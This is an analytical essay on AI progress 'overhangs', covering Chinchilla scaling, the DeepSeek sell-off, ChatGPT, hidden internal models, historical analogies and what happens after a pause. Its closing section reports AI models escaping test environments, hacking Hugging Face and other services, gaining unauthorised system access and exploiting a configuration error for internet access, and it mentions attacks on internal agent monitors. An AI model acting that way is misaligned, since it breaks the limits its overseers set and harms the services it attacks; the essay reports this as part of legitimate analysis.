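Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to work this out. They then tested the result on a large one, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Their formula for the loss is

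loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks with a larger model and the third with more text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give corrected constants from a later re-analysis: A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these, the two models compare as follows:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
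| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total avoidable loss | 0.182 | 0.157 |

Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. By this formula, DeepMind could have matched its performance with about half the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the saving at 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and fourfold for models the size of PaLM, from April 2022. The missed saving therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold saving equals about half a year of growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also puts the gain below tenfold over much of the range of compute in use, and notes that it is unknown which rule many developers followed. GPT-3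 and PaLM, at least, appear to have been built by the old rule, since each was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla.

The gain was visible in test scores. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 had scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla scored 67.6%, more than the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had expected on average for June 2023. Scores had risen by about ten points a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Gopher in December 2021, so Chinchilla was about five months ahead of that trend. At the slower pace the forecasters expected, it was eleven months ahead. A trend based on only two earlier models is unreliable, but both estimates are well short of two years.

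Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the mistake to how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which made short training runs look worse than they were. Pearce and Song traced it mainly to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters. The team had left the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers, out of its count and had worked mostly with small models, where these make up much of the total. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and counted every parameter, they got an exponent of 0.49. Leaving out the embeddings raised it to 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's figure, while changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

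Competition didn't expose the error because nearly every developer had trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. Four of the five large models in Hoffmann's comparison had trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, although their sizes ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. A company usually trains a model of that size only once, so it doesn't see how a different balance of model size and text would have performed.

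Once engineers knew, they needed more text but no new chips, and a single model could achieve the whole gain. Recognition of this kind can produce a jump, and in this case it probably produced a small one. The change didn't reach every developer at once. PaLM came out the following month with the old proportions, presumably because Google had already trained it.

Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so the same hardware could run about four times as many copies. Developers have since gone further. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they deliberately train small models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter so that the models need less compute to run. This wastes compute if training loss is the only measure, so an analyst could easily mistake a sensible choice for unused capacity.

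### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

In January 2025, investors were late to react to information that was already public. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had published a technical report on its V3 model in late December 2024, including details of how cheaply it had trained the model. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January. Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, about a month after the V3 report and a week after R1's release.

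*Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 15% that morning. They closed down 16.86%, which erased $589 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which depend on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%.

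A month's delay is short by the standards of the table above, though it looks embarrassing for a company worth about $3.5 trillion, whose investors had every reason to read the reports. Even if the value of the overlooked methods had grown 15-fold a year, a month's delay would have left an overhang of only 1.25 times. Part of the month may not have been a delay, since investors could have learned something new in the last week, such as how popular DeepSeek's models were becoming.

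It is also unclear what investors had recognised. NBC DFW attributed the sell-off to fear of competition from DeepSeek, whereas Investing.com pointed to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Nvidia praised R1 as a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", another name for using more inference compute, and that practice gives customers a reason to buy more chips. A method that saves compute can lower or raise demand for chips, depending on how much more people use AI when each use needs less compute. Big technology companies went on to increase their spending that year.

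Share prices can move suddenly without a sudden change in AI capability. DeepSeek had released the improvement before the shares fell, and other developers could already read how it worked. If the news had led developers to use a large overhang, the highest ECI score should have jumped, but it rose only in small steps that year.

### ChatGPT and the model that was already on sale

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million active users, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT was adapted from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early in 2022. OpenAI used the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT, apart from small differences in how it collected the data.

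Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the journalist Connie Loizos that outside developers had been able to use the model for about ten months. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls expecting somebody else to build a chatbot with it. OpenAI kept urging developers to do so, and eventually built one itself.

He may be too hard on the developers. Some of them complained that OpenAI's rules had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If they were right, those rules caused part of the ten-month delay, and only the rest came from slowness to recognise what the unused capacity was worth.

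OpenAI's own staff didn't see the value either. Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that in mid-November an executive told them to release a chatbot within two weeks. This confused some of them, because the company had spent the year preparing GPT-4. The chatbot's success then came as a shock inside the company.

AI use rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but capability barely changed. The large advance in capability came in March 2023 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had been working on since before ChatGPT's release. Someone who judged AI by what friends and colleagues were doing with it would have seen a jump in December 2022, while someone who tested the models every month would have seen very little change.

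ChatGPT could still have caused a later jump by convincing managers and investors to spend more on AI. It got their attention, but the largest training runs kept growing at about the same yearly rate as before. Companies may have needed the new investment just to maintain that rate, since each run cost several times as much as the last. They also had to buy chips to serve the new users.

### Do forecasters still lag?

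Forecasts give some idea of whether informed people judge AI progress accurately today. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used its regular survey to ask AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) what the best model would score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

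The example is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's 33% therefore means it solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. On such a small test, solving two or three more problems can look like several years of progress.

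The Forecasting Research Institute's next example doesn't depend on such a small test. A survey it opened on 20 April 2026 asked about the length of METR software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure then was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

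The experts' forecast implies that this length doubles about every seven months. AISI had found that it was doubling roughly every four months, which would take it from 1.5 hours to about six by December. The median expert therefore expected growth to slow markedly, though the data showed no slowdown.

Other forecasters have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a similar survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks as a group, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. One participant who published a personal score was too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This suggests that people may now be slower to anticipate AI's revenue than its capabilities.

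A forecaster's mistake leaves chips idle only if the people who control budgets share it, and there are signs that they don't. FRI's median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to increase their capital spending by 77% in 2026 alone. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that these companies expect faster growth than the median expert did.

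### When spending runs ahead of value

Investors may now be making the opposite mistake and overestimating what unused capacity is worth. Some of FRI's forecasters attribute high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, but the median expert's forecast is better evidence of uncertainty. Top AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in late 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this figure would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more.

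In the simple model, overspending is a negative delay. If investors pay in 2026 for chips that won't be worth using until 2028, L is −2, and with g at 3, developers own nine times as much as they can use well. Recognising the chips' value can't release unused capacity in that case, because people already overvalue them. But the chips would still exist, so if what developers lacked was better software, overspending would build the old kind of hardware overhang.

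Investors may still undervalue AI, but their doubts can no longer be holding back a hundredfold increase in spending. In 2020, Google could have paid for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 out of its ordinary budgets. The four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, and a hundred times that would be over $70 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year.

There is no fixed limit on how much money an engineering mistake can waste. The error in the 2020 scaling rule went unnoticed while companies spent millions of dollars on each training run, and it cost them more as the runs grew. Developers now test such rules far more carefully, but a similar error today would waste hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run, and they could still correct it without new chips.

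## Secret progress and jumps seen only by outsiders

A developer may also know exactly how much a new method improves its models, use it and tell nobody. The best model in existence then improves without the public noticing. When the developer shows the result, outsiders can see a sudden jump even though the best model is no better than it was the day before.

### How hidden time becomes an apparent jump

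Suppose the best model gains 15 points a year on the ECI, close to the recent pace, and its developer releases every model four months after finishing it. Outsiders always see the frontier as it was four months ago. The progress they can't see is

hidden progress = progress per year × time hidden = 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

If the developer drops the delay and releases its newest model, the best public score rises by 5 points in a day. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a four-month jump, even though the frontier has advanced at its usual pace throughout.

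A constant delay between developing a model and releasing it causes no jump. If every model comes out four months late, outsiders see the true rate of progress, four months behind. They are misled when the delay changes. If it grows from two months to eight over a year, they see six months of progress in twelve and may conclude that AI is slowing down. If the developer then reveals everything, they see the missing eight months of progress at once.

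At a steady pace, outsiders would have to be two years behind to see a two-year jump. A shorter delay is enough if progress speeds up in secret. At six times the old pace, four months of secret work can produce as much progress as two years did before. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* makes a similar point about employees, whose two months of inside information would be far more useful if AI were progressing faster.

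### When secrecy changes the frontier itself

Hiding a method can affect what other people build, although hiding a model doesn't make that model better. Suppose researchers find four improvements that each make training three times as efficient. If they publish, every developer adopts each improvement as it appears. The frontier then rises in four steps, each equal to 0.4 years of progress when effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

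Suppose two companies find two improvements each and keep them secret. Each company has a ninefold gain, but all four improvements together would give an 81-fold gain. The missing factor of nine is an overhang that neither company can see. If one of them buys the other, hires its best researchers or steals its code, it can put all four improvements into its next model and gain 0.8 years of progress in one step. Secrecy therefore slows progress at the frontier but makes a larger jump possible later. To gain two years this way, a company would have to acquire about five such improvements at once.

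A single developer could also save up its secret advances for one large training run, but it would have little reason to. Its staff could be using a better model in the meantime, and it would want to test each advance on a smaller model anyway. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, expect systems inside a company to change more continuously than products do, because no customers depend on a stable version. If so, outsiders may see sudden jumps where a secretive company's staff see steady progress.

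Secrecy can also weaken the predecessor argument, which relies on many developers trying to build the slightly worse system. Progress at the frontier still includes that intermediate step, but if one company keeps it secret, rivals can't copy it and only that company has any experience of it.

### Why the atomic bomb was such a large step

The atomic bomb is a good test of how much secrecy contributes, since a secret project produced one of the largest jumps on record. Weight for weight, the bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, while the best chemical explosives were only about twice as powerful. The 7,000-year jump mentioned earlier assumes an exponential trend, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still finds a jump of more than 3,000 years if the trend is linear.

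The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret for years, but it hid a working bomb for only three weeks, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. It had no secret stock of weaker atomic bombs, so the frontier itself jumped. If the project had been public, people could have watched the factories being built and guessed what was coming, but the record for explosive power would still have stayed near twice that of TNT until July 1945.

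In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) lists four features of the bomb that might explain the jump: new physics, massive spending, late understanding and a threshold. Secrecy isn't one of them. Grace also tries to work out how the four fit together.

Fission can release about 80 million megajoules from a kilogram of uranium, while a kilogram of TNT releases 4.6. Even a very inefficient nuclear bomb can therefore beat any chemical one, and the first bombs were inefficient. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT, a further 1,100-fold improvement over the first bombs in fifteen years.

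A better source of energy doesn't have to produce a jump. The first jet-propelled cars to beat cars with ordinary engines were only a little faster, though their speed record then rose more steeply. The first atomic bombs might also have used fission so inefficiently that they barely improved on TNT. Grace thinks the need for a critical mass ruled this out. With too little fissile material, or material that is too loosely contained, the chain reaction never gets going, so engineers could not start with a weak version.

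A commenter disputed this, pointing out that a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium can blow itself apart early and release little energy, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that Grace meant power for a given weight, and that the small weapon is much closer to other nuclear weapons on that measure. Neither settled whether a weak bomb would have been easier for the wartime project to build. If it was just as hard, the project had no reason to build one first.

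The spending seems to have sped up the bomb's development more than it increased the bomb's power. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by Grace's account around half of that went to enriching uranium by several methods in parallel. Other countries later built bombs for much less. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible only from about 1939, and then a huge war gave governments a reason to fund it immediately, which explains the date and the sudden spending. The size of the jump owes more to the physics, and the need for a critical mass probably contributed. Grace calls her guesses "pretty speculative".

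The bomb was much less impressive as a way of buying explosive power. AI Impacts gives these costs, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, production only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with a share of the whole project | $111,000 |

These are weak data. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral, just before take-off, that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for ordinary explosives cover only the explosive itself. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead estimates the cost per person killed. With the project's costs included, the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. Cost-effectiveness may therefore have risen steeply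 after 1945 without jumping that year.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason why nuclear weapons could bring a jump in destruction per kilogram but not per dollar. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Armies cared more about destruction per dollar. Similarly, an AI company could surprise everyone with a secret model that sets a huge record on some test but costs so much to run that customers get no more for their money than before.

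### How far ahead of the public are AI developers?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. This already seems to be happening. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) notes that Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

The delays that outsiders can date are short. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, on 7 April. At 15 points a year, outsiders would miss 1.7 points of progress in those six weeks. The delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less clear. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. If he meant the first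 version, which had come out seven months before he wrote, the delay was two to five months.

From April onward, anyone could read about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic restricted its use to partners in *Project Glasswing*, a programme to secure important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations. Forecasters could already include the model's test scores in their trends while most companies and criminals still could not use it.

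How long the public waits for a new capability now depends on the skill. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company also restricted the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations. The public may therefore be close to the frontier in writing or ordinary programming but far behind it in hacking.

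OpenAI revealed an unreleased model in October 2026 by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had written. Mathematicians can check the proofs, and a computer can check many of them, but OpenAI has warned that the rest could contain errors. The manuscripts are evidence of what the model can do in mathematics. Outsiders can't tell from them how it would score on the ECI, so they can't put the hidden progress into the formula.

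Insiders can be ahead even when everyone can buy the same model. Kwon and Casper report that companies use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and can let these versions run code and start training runs. A company can also spend far more inference compute on its own research than customers would pay for. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore want companies to report what share of their internal inference goes to the models that do such work.

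Companies might never release some models to the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One researcher thought a company would train a large model, keep it private, and train smaller, cheaper models to imitate its answers (distillation).

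All these examples come from companies that eventually disclosed something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers and the public know little about systems that companies use only internally, so the longest delays may be missing from the record.

### How long can an AI secret last?

Even projects with armed guards leak secrets. A reader's comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* cites an account that the mathematician John von Neumann was confident during the war that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design. AI companies have weaker defences. Their researchers can move to a rival and take what they know with them, and the interviewed researchers also expected insiders to leak milestones. Companies also have reasons to reveal their own progress, since they like to boast and need to sell their models to pay for the next ones.

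Publication and imitation help other laboratories catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. Distillation makes this easier because a rival can learn from a model's answers without knowing how its developer trained it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long this takes. Epoch AI compared the best of them with the best closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open models were four months behind. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the delay is six months. The longer delay better fits the 8-point gap in scores, since at 15 points a year, scores rise 5 points in four months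 and 7.5 in six.

Epoch AI's estimate for earlier years was slightly shorter, while the estimates for hacking are mostly longer:

| Source | What it compares | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

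AISI had earlier measured a delay of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the open models seem to have narrowed the gap there. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months.

If an advance stays out of reach for about four to eight months, secrecy alone is unlikely to produce a two-year jump at today's pace. For that to happen, progress inside the leading company would have to run at three to six times the rate outsiders expect. But the open-model delay is measured from when a closed model becomes public. Rivals can't distil a model that its developer never sells, and they may not know it exists. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading companies don't always release their best models. The delay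 is therefore good evidence about how fast imitators follow products, but much weaker evidence about a model like the one behind OpenAI's manuscripts.

### What outside evaluators could change

Regular disclosure would limit how long progress can stay hidden. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. At 15 points a year, at most 3.7 points of progress could go unreported in 90 days, compared with 5 in a four-month delay. The gain is small now but would matter far more if companies began holding models back for a year or if progress sped up. The scores would also have to come from tests that the best models haven't already mastered.

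Existing laws require less. Kwon and Casper explain that California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies submit these summaries in confidence, needn't include the underlying test data, and face no independent check. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that focus on testing a model just before its public release. That is too late to inform anyone about the model during the months when staff were already using it.

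Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. AI may be moving a little in that direction. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such access can be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

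An embedded evaluator who could test every checkpoint would know whether the company's most advanced models had suddenly improved or the company had stopped hiding gradual progress. Everyone else would learn this only if the evaluator could publish the results or pass them to a government. Evaluators also can't make a real jump more gradual. If a company combined several secret advances in one training run, its evaluators would learn of the resulting jump only shortly after the company did.

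Releasing the models themselves would close the gap more completely. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to keep up and concentrates power in the few companies that have the best systems. But delaying the release of a model that is very good at hacking gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the model.

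Disclosure could also speed up frontier development. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company reveals that it is moving compute to its own research, its rivals may feel pressure to do the same. They suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence and publishing only summaries. Rivals would then learn less, but they would also find it harder to copy the company's intermediate steps, and such copying keeps one company from pulling far ahead.

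## What happens when a pause ends

Suppose governments everywhere ban the training of more capable AI for five years, while chip makers keep improving their products. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than anyone had before, and AI may advance very quickly until it is back on its old trend. This is one of the main safety arguments against a pause, because researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and everyone else less time to get used to it, than if progress had never stopped.

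The argument needs four premises:

1. The ban ends completely.
2. Chips and other inputs improve as fast during the ban as they would have without it.
3. Investors and skilled people return quickly.
4. Developers can start much larger training runs at once.

Even if all four are true, the size of the overhang depends on which inputs keep growing. In the yearly figures from *From AGI to ASI* given earlier, better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, larger spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, which makes 11.25 altogether. At those rates, a five-year ban would leave these overhangs:

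| What keeps growing during the ban | Overhang | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 7.6 times | 0.8 |
| Hardware and spending | 740 times | 2.7 |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 180,000 times | 5 |

Better chips alone would make up for less than one of the five years lost to the ban. A large overhang would build up only if people kept spending more on chips throughout the ban, even though they couldn't use them to train bigger models, or kept improving algorithms they couldn't test at full scale.

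In the last row, AI only returns to its old trend, which AI Impacts does not count as a jump. But after five years with the same models, people would probably care more about the change since last month than about a trend line from before the ban.

### Several hundred graphs and one near match

In 2023, an AI Impacts researcher looked for other technologies that had stopped and then caught up. He examined several hundred graphs from the group's own case studies and a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production over time. He wanted a clear trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back towards the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to have caused the halt, and better inputs had to have driven the recovery. Optical fibre's growth fit the pattern, but he excluded it because its engineers had been waiting for three linked changes. He excluded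 particle accelerators for a similar reason, because each design had run into diminishing returns until physicists switched to a new one.

The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed of any vehicle over a kilometre or a mile. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. It rose again in 1947 but made little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It then stalled again without quite reaching the trend line fitted to 1920–1940.

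Even this case was a fast catch-up rather than a jump, since the first jet cars to hold the record were only a little faster than the cars they beat. Low stakes also partly explain the long delay. The most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and nobody earns much by owning one. If land speed had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner.

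Prohibition looks like a good test of whether costs fall suddenly when a pause ends, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. Industry improved a great deal in those years, and distillers abroad kept working, so American producers should have been able to make drink much more cheaply afterwards. The researcher could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, but this is weak evidence because of the Great Depression.

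Nuclear power is still restricted. American plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules came in and costs rose sharply. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to where they were. If they expected costs to catch up fully to where the old trend would be today, they would predict a millionfold cut. The comparison is a little unfair, since that trend comes from only four years of data and the cost of materials alone would stop prices falling that far.

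The researcher concluded that catch-up after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. But most of the several hundred graphs contain no halt imposed from outside, so they can't show what happens after one. It is very rare for a technology to be halted for years and then completely freed, and the search may have found only two cases.

### The American navy after the treaties

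The most detailed of the other examples readers offered was the limit on warships that the great powers agreed to at the Washington Naval Conference in 1922. The treaty nearly stopped the building of new battleships and lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By one reader's count, which treats an escort carrier as 30% of a large one, the American carrier fleet was 8.4 times as big by 1945. Aircraft had also improved greatly while few ships were being built, so the new carriers had much better planes.

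The AI Impacts researcher found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show a catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. A naval blogger later convinced him not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

Better data might not help much. A country's naval tonnage depends mainly on how much it chooses to spend, and the United States would have built a huge fleet in wartime whether or not a treaty had limited it before. The blogger thought the navy would have had fewer carriers in 1945 without the war. This case therefore gives little support to the idea that lifting a limit causes a catch-up by itself. It does suggest that if a war ends a pause, an all-out effort could follow.

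Another reader proposed studying patents. When the patent on an important input expires, the input's price often falls quickly, and manufacturers can use much more of it. Unlike most bans, patents end completely and on a known date, so they would test the first premise better than most of the cases above. The test would still be imperfect, because everyone can prepare for that date.

### Would chips keep improving?

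The land speed record was an unusually good candidate for an overhang because racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not slow engine development. AI, by contrast, is one of the main uses of graphics chips and the only use of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. If a ban cut demand, chip makers would earn less and have less reason to develop the next generation.

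How much demand for chips would fall depends on what the ban covers. A ban on all use of AI would eliminate most of it, whereas a ban on larger training runs would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. They might keep buying chips to run those models, and could use the chips for training once the ban ended.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Assuming the total stock grows at the same rate, a five-year ban that didn't slow this growth would leave the stock 98 times as large, an overhang worth 1.9 years of progress at 11.25-fold growth a year. If companies instead bought only as much each year as in the last year before the ban, the stock would be four times as large, an overhang worth about seven months. Both figures would be smaller after subtracting worn-out chips.

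The other premises look doubtful too. Governments find it easier to pass a rule than to repeal one, and the groups that won a temporary ban would still be there to defend it. Biologists accepted a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar replaced it with detailed guidelines the next year. Regulators have since relaxed some of these guidelines, but the field still has stricter rules than before the halt.

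Investors might return within months of a five-year ban ending, but students who chose other careers during the ban would not suddenly become AI researchers. A reader made a similar point about nuclear power. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If governments relaxed the rules tomorrow, the industry would still have to rebuild its workforce, mines and factories, so he expected growth to start slowly and then speed up.

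Developers could probably start larger runs sooner than they did after GPT-3, because they would already own big data centres. They would still have to learn how to train at the new scale. At fivefold growth a year, absorbing the 740-fold overhang would take about four years.

### Working below a legal limit

The strongest counterargument came from a reader who imagined a ban that limits the size of each model. Developers would then work hard on everything the limit allows, as navies did under the Washington treaty. American designers got better performance out of ships of the permitted weight, and Italy misreported its ships' weight.

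If a pause limited training to fewer than 10^26 operations per model, companies might connect 10 to 100 smaller models into a system that can do factory work. They might also write shared software that lets any model control any robot, and build realistic simulations for testing new models. Chip makers might design processors only for AI, as they did for Bitcoin mining. Once the pause ended, a developer could train a much larger model and plug it into all of this. One reader expected improvement to become very fast, perhaps too fast to control.

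This is the joint release described earlier, triggered by a single change in the law. The objection about demand doesn't apply, because customers would pay for the smaller systems throughout the ban. But systems useful enough to sell also make the overhang smaller. If connected small models can already run a factory, AI has kept improving during the ban, and the first large model has less to add. The danger is greatest if sales of the small systems can fund the robots and chips, but those systems lack some ability that appears only in large models.

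Algorithms are harder to stockpile than robots. If an algorithm's gains grow with compute, as the Transformer's did, researchers could not confirm them until after the ban, so some of the progress would come gradually.

The reader also accepted that a pause never leaves AI more advanced than it would have been without one. In his example, a ban from 2030 to 2035 makes the years after 2035 more eventful than 2030 to 2035 would have been, but AI in 2040 is still less advanced than it would have been without the ban.

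### Is it smoother to build AI sooner?

Some people concerned about AI have argued that if a pause builds up an overhang, developing AI as fast as possible should keep an overhang from forming. In their view, the most capable systems would always need a large part of the world's computing hardware, so no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Sam Altman used this argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's speed.

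They reject it partly because an AI that needs much of the world's hardware might still be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands of systems could run on the same machines. There seems to be plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also doubt that a steady supply of smarter AIs would teach anyone how to make them safe. In their view, developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they want, and building the next one earlier does nothing to solve that.

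The first objection is partly right, because using all the chips prevents an overhang of idle chips but not of undiscovered algorithms. The second objection is less convincing as an absolute claim, because researchers do learn something from the failures of real systems. It is harder to say whether they learn enough in the time a faster schedule leaves them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which they think exposed his argument as an excuse. His behaviour can't make the argument false, and chips that a company uses as soon as it buys them are not an overhang. But the purchases do reveal a weakness in the "sooner is smoother" claim, which assumes that chips improve at their own pace, whatever AI does. Impressive AI attracts money that pays for more chips, so a faster start would have brought the hardware forward too, just as a pause would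 hold it back. The more closely chips depend on demand from AI, the weaker both the claim and the case against pausing become.

### The halts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused part of their training. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies mainly paused reinforcement learning (RL), which takes place in simulated settings called environments. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again.

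| Company | What stopped | For how long | What stayed on hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned RL run, until 28 August, and some small experimental runs |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Some environments that needed a manual check or a better monitor |
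| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Nothing reported |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and the second from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of the pause in the third row comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

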